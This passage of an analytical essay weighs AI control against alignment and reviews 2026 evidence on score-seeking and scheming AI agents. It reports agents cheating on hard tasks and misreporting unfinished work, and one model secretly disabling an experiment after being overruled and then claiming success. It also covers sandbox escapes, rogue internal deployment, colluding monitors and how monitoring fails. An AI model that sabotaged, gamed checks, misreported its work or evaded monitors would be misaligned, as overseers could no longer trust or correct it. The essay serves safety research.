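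In an August 2026 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, argued that current institutions could not align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Bowkis on the analysis of automated alignment, strongly disagreed (transcript in gustaf, 2026). Irving can therefore take the problem of uncheckable research seriously without accepting anything like the commenter's 99%.

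### Whether control prevents useful accidents

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that control could do harm. He reasoned that control makes little difference if alignment is going well, but if it is going badly, control might prevent medium-sized accidents that would have frightened people into acting, while failing to prevent a full takeover. He expected society, which has many ways of resisting a single agent that tries to seize power, to stop most of the attempts that control would have stopped, and to learn from them.

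Kulveit doubted that anyone would learn as much from incidents stopped inside a company. He expected bland statements that the safety systems had worked as designed. He pointed out that fatal aviation accidents led to public regulation even where people in the industry already knew about the underlying faults. He also compared control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not a great one. People feel safe and build near the river, so the great flood does more damage. One commenter replied that this argument meant leaving existing houses unprotected because of mistakes people might make later.

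Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful overall. He argued that looking for misconduct should produce more evidence of misalignment, and that without control a company might never notice an attempted rogue deployment or sabotaged research. Neither would cause a dramatic public accident if it succeeded. The most useful accident would involve an escaped AI that caused obvious damage but was too weak to gain real power. He thought this fairly unlikely, because a strategic AI would probably wait until it had a good chance of success.

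The two-stage model can represent this disagreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a serious warning would cut the risk from superintelligence from 99% to 97%, and that without control the chance of a warning is 50%. The chance of survival without control is then 1.8%. If control halves the risk from early AI but lowers the chance of a warning to 20%, survival falls to 1.33%. If control raises the chance of a warning to 60%, as Greenblatt's reasoning suggests it might, survival rises to 2.09%. When the risk from superintelligence is this high, control would reduce survival even if it lowered the chance of a warning only from 50% to 44%. The effect of control on warnings could therefore matter more than the early disasters it prevents.

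Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Greenblatt had not expected accidents visible to the public until it was too late, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer without coming close to taking over. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved, so better control might well have prevented the break-in and the warning it gave. Kulveit's prediction about bland statements also looks reasonable, since Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the truth was much worse than the first announcements had implied. But the accident led directly to more control, because OpenAI responded by tightening its monitoring.

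### The dispute in 2026

Critics now use the argument about warnings against much of alignment research too. Halberstadt's *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) describes a dispute over "prosaic" alignment, improving the behaviour of models like today's. Opponents say the methods won't work on superintelligence, help companies release more powerful models, and make an alarming accident less likely. Supporters reply that researchers are learning things that may help later, or at least making it safe to use the next generation or two of AI for research. Halberstadt doubts that companies unable to align their models would slow down. He expects them to use superficial fixes that appear to work and then fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

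People who favour alignment over control disagree about how far to shift effort towards it. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu had earlier urged many alignment researchers to consider moving to control instead. He argued that people should move until extra work in either field would reduce the risk equally, which he guessed would happen at a split of about 50/50. Others would now put about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control, roughly double their estimate of the present ratio. They argue that control has to defeat an opponent that improves with every new model, so even good work may keep AIs contained for only a little longer. Alignment researchers have to deal with a difficult training process, but it is not an intelligent opponent.

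Defenders of control research answer that companies already pay for much alignment work because well-behaved models sell, so an extra researcher may contribute more by working on control. They also point out that a scheming AI too weak to take over could still sabotage the alignment research that people are relying on.

Better ways of checking AI-written safety research are the clearest example of a project that would serve both fields. If a reviewer can tell that an experiment does not support its conclusion, it matters little at first whether the agent was careless or hostile. The overlap is only partial, because a hostile agent can study the review process and hide its errors where reviewers rarely look. Shlegeris recommended studying the two cases separately because he thought they called for somewhat different techniques.

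## The case for focusing on models that seek good scores

An agent that wants a good score may put its effort into whatever its reviewers are likely to check, and so hand in bad safety research without being careless or hostile. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that such fitness-seeking models should be central to how companies plan for misaligned AI. He thinks fitness-seeking is more likely than scheming and easier to defend against, so the same amount of work removes more risk. He accepts that a schemer would be more dangerous, and he calls his analysis speculative.

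### What these models want

Developers train advanced models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an earlier Redwood Research post by Mallen, describes several motivations that a model might develop as a result.

One thing a model that seeks good scores might want is high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match a conversation. If a model writes code and then earns a separate reward for finding bugs in it, the writing and the checking are two episodes. A model that cares only about the current episode will readily expose mistakes it made in earlier ones.

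A narrower motive is to have each action reinforced. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the next two, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the action's return. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is usual with language models, this motive and the wish for a high episode reward lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour if developers score each step separately, because a model might then have no reason at one step to protect the reward it received at another.

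A model might also want to be the one that does the work once the company deploys it, even if this means giving up some reward in training. Mallen calls such a model a deployment influence-seeker. It resembles a schemer, except that it wants deployment for its own sake rather than as a means to some later goal.

Mallen expects such motives mainly because they are simple. A schemer needs extra reasoning to connect a good score today with power later, and to decide when to stop seeking the score. If the model never uses that reasoning in training, the reasoning may weaken and leave a model that just seeks the score. This is plausible, but nobody knows how strongly training favours simple motives. Training could also produce narrow habits that happen to score well, such as copying in the expected answers to faulty tests. Mallen does not count these as fitness-seeking.

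The experimental evidence that training encourages score-seeking is stronger than the evidence that the resulting models are not schemers. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models exploited flaws in their task specifications. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the motive more directly. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded a certain coding style and the developer preferred its opposite, while the other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' use of the style showed how far the model followed the grader.

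When Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow over the run. The test cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to gain influence later, so the result makes both fitness-seeking and scheming more likely. *Demand characteristics* reanalyses an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research and argues that reward-seeking explains one model's behaviour better than scheming does, but this conclusion also depends on judging between motives that can produce the same behaviour.

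### Why they should be easier to handle

Many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with very little. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that wants three to five paperclips by five o'clock. The second can get nearly everything it wants without taking anything from anyone. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* therefore proposes that developers give a model the small rewards it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The rewards must also meet certain conditions, such as not making the model less useful and not risking making it much more ambitious.

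Fitness-seekers also have less reason to help one another. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. A schemer's copies might share a goal and cover for each other, but a monitor that cares only about its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misconduct. Mallen considers this difference crucial but sees exceptions. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent because it expects the company to withdraw every copy if it discovers the misconduct. Developers could also make models less selfish by scoring them on the success of a whole deployment, so that every action served the same reward.

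Recent evidence somewhat weakens the assumption that these models are selfish. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some agents in the Hugging Face break-in risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises newer work in which recent models also cared about raising the scores of peer agents. If that is common, using one copy of a model to monitor another will be less reliable than Mallen hoped.

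Developers should also notice most fitness-seekers sooner. A model that wants reward on the current episode cannot wait for a better opportunity in a later one. Developers could use an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated system. A reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the company will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker would hide its motive to protect its chances of deployment. The test also fails if the model does not believe the offer.

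Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported the problem. But Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it knew it was being tested. It may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less.

Noticing the problem may not lead a company to fix it. Mallen expects that a company in a race will have to deploy a visibly misaligned model, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind. Training against the signs may select for models that show fewer of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training method produces an aligned model 30% of the time, a visible reward-seeker 60% of the time and a hidden influence-seeker or schemer 10% of the time. If the company discards every visible case and starts again,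 the chance that it ends up with a misaligned model falls from 70% to 25%, but any remaining misalignment is hidden. If it instead trains against the visible cases and half of them learn to hide, the chance of hidden misalignment rises to 40%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement is hard to interpret, because the motive to score well may have weakened, or the models may have become better at telling which cheating people will notice.

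### Four routes to a catastrophe

Mallen thinks that four mechanisms account for most of the risk from misaligned AI that does not scheme. They become dangerous at different stages.

The danger that has already begun is what Mallen calls Potemkin work, which looks good wherever somebody might check it and is poor elsewhere. Wentworth's warning about bad safety research applies whatever the cause, but Mallen attributes the problem to the model's motive. A fitness-seeker may be able to do better research but aims only at what reviewers can measure. Its work should improve quickly once the score captures what people want, whereas a model that lacks the skill will do poor work under any scoring. Mallen thinks a little training with better scoring might be enough, or even just a description of the new scoring if the model has learned to trust its developers.

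Mallen expects Potemkin work to harm safety research more than it harms efforts to make AI more capable, because developers can use benchmarks to check whether a model has become more capable. A company could therefore greatly speed up its AI development while its safety research remained too poor to keep up. He allows that poor work could help if it slowed AI development and people used the extra time to do the safety research themselves, although it could also leave society worse informed.

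Another danger is that a model's motives change after release. One copy might acquire an ambitious goal by chance or because somebody gave it an extremely ambitious task. It might tell a small lie to get a good score and then take larger risks to keep the lie hidden. Or it might realise that nobody is calculating a reward any more and have to decide what it wants instead. Mallen thinks long-term goals would tend to win in such cases, because an AI with a long-term goal has a reason to persuade other copies to adopt it, unlike an AI that wants reward now. The goal could spread through shared memory, messages or code.

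With enough copies, a rare change becomes likely to happen somewhere. If each of 100,000 copies independently had a 1 in 50,000 chance of acquiring such a goal, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one did. Whether the goal would then spread is less certain. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating spreads easily. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop the spread, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new task with no record of other agents' work, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

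This is strong evidence that agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, but weaker evidence that they would adopt an ambitious goal, because copying a cheat helps an agent pass its own task and copying a plan to gain power usually would not. Mallen thinks the most plausible way for AI used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control is a change of motive that spreads between agents, though he considers every such route implausible with current models.

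A model that is satisfied by small rewards can also be bribed with them. A person or another AI could promise to reward a fitness-seeker for helping to take power from its developer. The promise would be credible if the briber seemed likely to win, because keeping it would take very few resources. Mallen suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that a model might even help without being offered a reward, if it expects whoever ends up in power to reward those who helped. Bribery and unstable motives both become more serious problems as models get better at reflecting on why they act as they do.

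The last danger is that a highly capable fitness-seeker takes control to secure its reward, which could happen even if its goal is modest. Suppose a model believes it has a 99% chance of getting what it wants from people and a 99.9% chance of getting it by force. If it cares about nothing else, it will use force. A weaker model with only an even chance of succeeding by force would cooperate. Mallen somewhat doubts that AIs able to take over would still be fitness-seekers, partly because competition and reflection may have given them more ambitious motives by then.

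### What worst-case control covers

| Mechanism | When it becomes dangerous | Effect of worst-case control |
|---|---|---|
| Work made only to look good | Already, and more so as AIs take over AI development | Does not improve the work |
| Motives that turn ambitious and spread | As models become able to reflect on their aims | Helps to detect and block the resulting attacks while models are weak enough to contain |
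| Manipulation by other actors | At about the same stage | Helps against early attacks, but is unreliable where the risk is greatest |
| Seizing control to secure the reward | When force becomes the most reliable option | Unreliable |

Safeguards that pass a worst-case test, in which every copy of a model tries to defeat them, should also stop a fitness-seeker of the same ability from attacking. But a fitness-seeker that turns in a shallow study has not attacked anything, so a monitor that checks for attacks may not flag it. Mallen concludes that control does not directly address the main dangers from these models, although he still wants more of it than there is now.

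Mallen also thinks that worst-case tests undervalue some useful safeguards, such as monitoring a model with copies of itself. If the people playing the attacker control every copy, they control the monitor too. He proposes a test in which they control only a small, perhaps random, share of the model's actions and must use those to cause a failure somewhere else. This is a good way to measure whether one bad copy could spread its motives to the rest, but it would make a model whose copies already shared a goal look safer than it is.

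Using copies of a model to monitor it has limits even if the copies don't collude. A monitor that seeks reward may let an attack through if it expects that people would not recognise the attack and so would not reward a report. Training the model on what its monitors catch may also teach it to get past them.

Companies could also give agents smaller jobs. An agent told to advance the whole field of AI might find many reasons to get around its safeguards, while one told to improve a single step of training on a small budget would have fewer. However, many agents with narrow jobs would probably coordinate less well.

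Of the effort spent directly on fitness-seeking, Mallen would give about 30% to alignment, including better scoring, and about 15% to control methods designed for these models. He would give 10% to making any fitness-seeking motives less dangerous, 10% to satisfying those motives and running honest tests, and the remaining 35% to everything else, including 5% to resistance to manipulation. Alignment gets the largest share even though he thinks it is the least neglected area.

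### The case for planning against schemers

Carlsmith's report gives the best argument for treating schemers as the standard threat. Like control researchers, he was thinking about early AIs of roughly human ability. He was most concerned with these AIs and with whether people could get useful safety research out of them. He judged schemers the most frightening kind of model because they actively hide their misalignment as part of a long-term plan to disempower people.

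An honest test works less well on a schemer, because developers do not know what it wants and so cannot tell what to offer it. Even a good offer may be worth less to the schemer than the power it hopes to gain by waiting. A schemer also has a reason to act before a takeover is possible. Suppose no AI could take over for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episodes last a week gains nothing by preparing for a takeover, and might report another AI that was preparing for one if doing so earned it reward. A schemer could spend those months weakening the company's security and misdirecting its research.

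Carlsmith applied the same distinction to research that people cannot check. He compared the reward-seeker's work to software written to impress a manager who does not understand computers, and the schemer's to software written to secretly embezzle from the company. The manager may miss the faults in both, but the second program is far more dangerous because its faults serve a purpose. On this view, Potemkin work is a real problem, but people are more likely to survive it than scheming.

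Carlsmith conceded that a reward-seeker with very long episodes can behave much like a schemer, and that companies may well train models on long tasks. He also conceded that schemers might behave more like reward-seekers by avoiding early sabotage, because they would lose so much if they were caught. He was writing in 2023, when the case for expecting schemers was mostly theoretical.

Shlegeris defends worst-case planning on more practical grounds in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. In his tests, he assumes, among other things, that AIs know exactly which safeguards are in place, plan without leaving visible reasoning and coordinate across all their copies. He finds each assumption plausible. Testing whether a model has these abilities would be much harder than assuming it does, and would give companies more room to make flawed arguments for safety.

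But Shlegeris does not think most of the risk comes from situations where all the assumptions hold. The first dangerous models may be less competent and less consistent than those assumptions imply. He thinks about half of control research should assume the worst. He has become less enthusiastic about this approach because its great advantage was that it supported clear proofs of safety, which he no longer expects companies to produce.

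Which opponent to focus on depends on how much risk each poses and how much of that risk the work would remove. Suppose a year's work on worst-case defences removes 5% of the risk from schemers and 5% of the risk from fitness-seekers, while a year's work designed for fitness-seekers removes 20% of the risk from them and none of the risk from schemers. The specialised work does more good unless schemers pose more than three times as much total risk as fitness-seekers. If a schemer would do ten times as much damage as a fitness-seeker, the specialised work does more good only when fitness-seekers are more than about 3.3 times as likely. If half of the risk from fitness-seekers comes from poor research, which worst-case defences do not prevent, the threshold for total risk rises from three times to three and a half times.

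The choice therefore depends heavily on how much risk each kind of work removes. Mallen gives reasons to think specialised work is more productive, but no measurements. Splitting the effort, as Shlegeris suggests, is sensible while those amounts are so uncertain.

### Where the two threats meet

Real models may have mixed motives. Carlsmith asks whether such a model is enough of a schemer to behave in the ways that make schemers dangerous. Mallen answers that a weak desire for long-term power would probably not stop a reward-seeker from revealing itself in an honest test, where the immediate reward is large. But the same desire could lead to early sabotage, because the model may lose almost no reward by planting a weakness in some code. A company could therefore correctly identify a model as a reward-seeker and still be wrong to assume that it would not prepare for a later takeover.

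Unstable motives could also lead to rogue internal deployment, the threat at the top of Greenblatt's list. Mallen thinks that even a fairly weak fitness-seeker might start one, perhaps just to explore its surroundings without a monitor. The unmonitored copy would then have time to think at length, which makes its conclusions hard to predict. It would also have a reason to conceal the deployment, since people would eventually discover it unless an AI prevented them. An agent that began with no ambition might therefore end up planning against its developers.

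Mallen acknowledges a gap in this story. A copy that believes nobody is monitoring it probably also believes that nobody will train or reward it, so it is unclear why it would help the agent that started it. It might do so out of habit, or the first agent might find a way around the problem.

If the story is right, preventing unmonitored copies matters earlier than Greenblatt's extreme case suggests. He was most worried about a deployment large enough to control a company's research, but a few chips might be enough for one copy to change its aims and pass them on. Mallen accepts that thorough testing before release may be enough for current models if testers find nothing close to the necessary motives. For later models, he wants companies to limit hidden communication between agents and keep auditing the agents' motives for as long as they are in use.

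## What the evidence says about AI agents' motives and abilities

Greenblatt's highest priority depends on what AI agents could get away with inside a company, while Mallen's priorities depend on what the agents are likely to want. METR looked for evidence on both for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The report was the first systematic outside study of whether the agents working inside AI companies could start rogue deployments.

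### METR's study of four companies

For METR's assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about the models' abilities and rate of improvement, and about how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whole companies because the risk from an agent depends on its permissions and monitoring as well as on the model.

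METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Motive corresponds to p in the earlier formula, and means and opportunity together determine q.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

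The agents were much better at engineering than at deception. When progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an opponent would respond. David Rein, the METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating it. Anthropic's best internal models were little better than chance at telling the two kinds apart, according to 80,000 Hours' commentary *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

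The commentary also describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four runs. An escaped AI that cannot earn money would have to steal chips or find an ally, so this result supports Greenblatt's decision to rank self-exfiltration below rogue internal deployment.

To judge motive, METR gathered incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests, and rated each one on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, such as by leaving a restricted environment or taking resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

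METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to finish. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular older model, but the account it needed had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only its output, so it used a free model it found online instead. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

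METR knew of no agent that had, outside artificial scenarios, taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours concluded that an agent that started a rogue deployment in mid-2026 would do so mainly to get more computing power for its task. The top threat on Greenblatt's list could therefore come from the kind of model Mallen worries about.

On opportunity, METR found that company monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but that its quality varied and a skilled person could defeat it. Current models would find it very hard to do so, because they would have to write out their plans, which a monitor could read. Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any one bad action. But an agent would need many such actions to achieve anything serious, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. Greenblatt's ranking would be most convincing if agents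 could go uncaught for months, which is much longer than Rein expected.

Separating small rogue deployments from large ones can change the ranking. In the earlier worked example, rogue internal deployment had an expected loss of 1.0 and sabotaged safety research had 0.9. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that agents have a 20% chance of attempting a small deployment, a 50% chance of succeeding if they try, and a severity of 1. For a large deployment, the figures are 2%, 1% and 100. The combined expected loss is then 0.12, far below the 0.9 for sabotaged research. If better models raised the large deployment's chance of success to 50%, the total would be 1.1 and rogue deployment would rank first again. METR's findings are therefore a reason to put sabotaged research ahead of rogue deployment for the models of early 2026, but they don't settle the order for later models.

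### How far to trust METR's conclusions

Any participating company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. If a company with worse safeguards had done so, readers would not know, and the industry would look safer than it is. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

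METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledged that this affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

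These conditions would mostly lead METR to understate the danger, so its conclusion that agents could plausibly start a small deployment is more reliable than its conclusion that they could not sustain a large one.

The reassuring conclusion, that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment, is also the one most likely to be out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published one by early December. Its November assessment of Anthropic dealt with how much AI speeds up research. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A new study would be most useful if it tested stealth and strategic planning, because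 weakness in those areas is the main reason to think that agents could not sustain a large deployment.

### Models that try to look successful

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt described similar misconduct from his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and often on long and difficult projects. The models oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the parts that it was most likely to get wrong and that a program could not easily check.

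When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually admitted at once that it had not. This makes a determined plan to deceive him less likely. It also suggests that the model may have known, at some level, that it was handing in incomplete work.

Greenblatt thinks these models seek apparent success. He compares this to fitness-seeking, but suspects that much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a single goal. He does not think the models are sabotaging anything on purpose. He thinks the main cause of the behaviour is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

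Asking a separate copy of the model to review the work helped in straightforward cases. On harder projects, a misleading write-up could convince the reviewer that the work was sound, sometimes even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the kind of cheating involved. Runs in which the model cheated could also get better reviews than runs in which it achieved more. A company that measures its agents' honesty by having other agents grade them may therefore overestimate it.

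This is one expert's experience, mostly with one company's models, and Greenblatt acknowledged that his tasks were unusual. He could not always tell whether a model was unwilling or unable to do the work. But METR also found in its tests that Opus 4.6 often cheated on very hard tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from how he uses the models.

The findings favour giving more attention to safety research that people cannot easily check. Greenblatt thought this misalignment was probably doing only modestly more damage to safety work than to work on AI's abilities. He expected the gap to grow because companies would first fix the faults that matter most commercially. He saw about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar misalignment was very likely to persist on questions where experts often disagree and checking an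 answer is not much easier than producing one.

In 2025, Greenblatt ranked getting unsabotaged work on hard-to-check tasks sixth. His later experience is a reason to rank this goal higher, even if the models do not mean to sabotage the work.

He also described a version of Mallen's worry that removing visible misconduct can leave hidden misalignment. Training may reward cheating, while companies select the training methods whose models behave best in use. A schemer would do well in both training and use, though other kinds of model could too. Some training techniques might make a schemer less likely to emerge.

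### Covert sabotage in simulations

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for misconduct in simulated workplaces. The researchers wrote scenarios, used an AI auditor to play them out with models from six companies, and read the transcripts. They found agents secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

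The sabotage scenario is the most relevant one for ranking threats. An agent working on a fictional alignment project objects to an experiment that would remove some of a model's internal representations related to introspection. The project leader overrules the objection and restricts where the agent can post. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It disclosed the change only after the leader asked direct questions.

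Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 runs but told the team each time. This is still a failure of control, but a far less dangerous one, because the team knows its experiment did not run as planned.

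In this scenario, Gemini acted on an objection to the work itself. That motive fits neither of the two main accounts of misalignment, because Gemini was not obviously trying to gain power and spoiling the experiment would not have earned it a better score. This supports Greenblatt's high ranking for sabotage of safety research, and Anthropic's decision to treat undermining a particular project as a separate pathway. It also suggests that a company would be unwise to plan only for models that seek good scores.

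The rates are weak evidence of how often such sabotage happens in practice. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined the scenario against a few models, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have sabotaged a different experiment. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare misconduct. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs, and one that did so in one run in a thousand would have a 98% chance.

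Gemini may also have been reacting to the artificial setting. In 12 of its 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is too small to show that suspicion changed its behaviour, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### Whether newer models behave better

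In November, Anthropic reported that in its controlled tests, the new Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to leave its sandbox, the restricted environment in which a developer runs an agent (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

If this improvement carries over to real work, developers can reduce misconduct that they know how to measure, including this kind of overreach. Companies may then deal with it without much help from safety researchers. That would be a reason for those researchers to put extra effort into misconduct that ordinary tests miss, such as subtly bad research.

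But Mythos 5.2 also seems to recognise tests more often than its predecessors. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even of whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

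A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an older model leaves its sandbox in 40% of test scenarios. A newer model never leaves when it suspects a test, but otherwise leaves as often as the older one. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, the same share as in the audits, its measured rate falls to about 23%. If it suspects a test in 95% of scenarios, the rate falls to 2%, although the model would behave no better in real use.

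The audits were separate from the sandbox tests, so they cannot show how much of Mythos 5.2's improvement is real. Anthropic could estimate this by comparing scenarios where the model suspected it was being tested with scenarios where it did not, as Lynch and colleagues did for Gemini.

### What observed misconduct leaves out

Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind monitored a million coding tasks, and that most of the flagged events did not stem from adversarial intent and often came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. Anthropic found misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. It found no sandbagging or long-running strategic deception. It also attributed the 2026 break-ins at outside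 organisations partly to models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

All this favours Mallen's view that models that pursue success too aggressively are the main problem at present. But monitors detect some kinds of misconduct more easily than others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its count of detected cases as a lower bound even for ordinary cheating, and a schemer would try much harder to hide its misconduct.

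Suppose a company detects half of all clumsy cheating but only one in a hundred acts of planned sabotage. If it finds 99 cases of cheating and one of sabotage, the true totals would be about 198 and 100. Sabotage would then account for about a third of the misconduct, even though it made up only 1% of the incidents found. This estimate would be very uncertain because it relies on a single detected case of sabotage. If the company had found no sabotage, it still could not assume that there was none.

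METR's evidence on stealth is somewhat reassuring, because agents that make obvious mistakes when they try to hide would probably have left evidence if many of them had been scheming in early 2026. This argument does not cover a schemer that is waiting, since it may have done nothing suspicious yet. The argument will also weaken as models get better at hiding.

Visible reasoning is probably becoming a weaker guide too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent from its actions and reasoning are weakening, some faster than they had expected. METR's confidence in monitoring depended partly on models needing to reason in writing. In its August risk report, Anthropic also listed the possibility of sudden changes in abilities and tendencies as models grow. These are reasons to keep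 preparing for schemers, even though the record of observed misconduct is a good reason to work on score-seeking now.

### The October 2026 review

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would apply outside the experiment.

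Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. They gave the same rating to six of the eight properties, including reward hacking (cheating to get a better score), persuasion, and strategic deception, which had the broadest supporting evidence. They rated autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, as only "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results.

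On this evidence, threats that depend on deceiving people, such as sabotaged research, have somewhat stronger support than self-exfiltration, which depends on replication. This matches Greenblatt's order, though two conflicting studies are weak evidence. The review is less useful for judging Wentworth's argument because it covers only AIs that seek power, not cases in which people wrongly trust AI with important decisions.

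The evidence is also old, covering models available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues warned that such reviews may always lag behind the newest systems. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That rating is hard to reconcile with how often Mythos 5.2 appears to recognise tests, although some of the older studies measured a model's knowledge about itself, which is a different ability from recognising tests.

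None of the 19 studies scored highly for how well its results would apply in real use. Better experiments could fix that for some threats. A company can give agents real coding tasks and count how often they cheat, but it cannot responsibly let an agent try to escape onto the open internet to see whether it would survive. Uuk and colleagues therefore advised regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, because doing so would make the dangers that are hardest to test safely look less serious than they are.

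## Whether attacks on outsiders, manipulation and sandbagging are ranked too low

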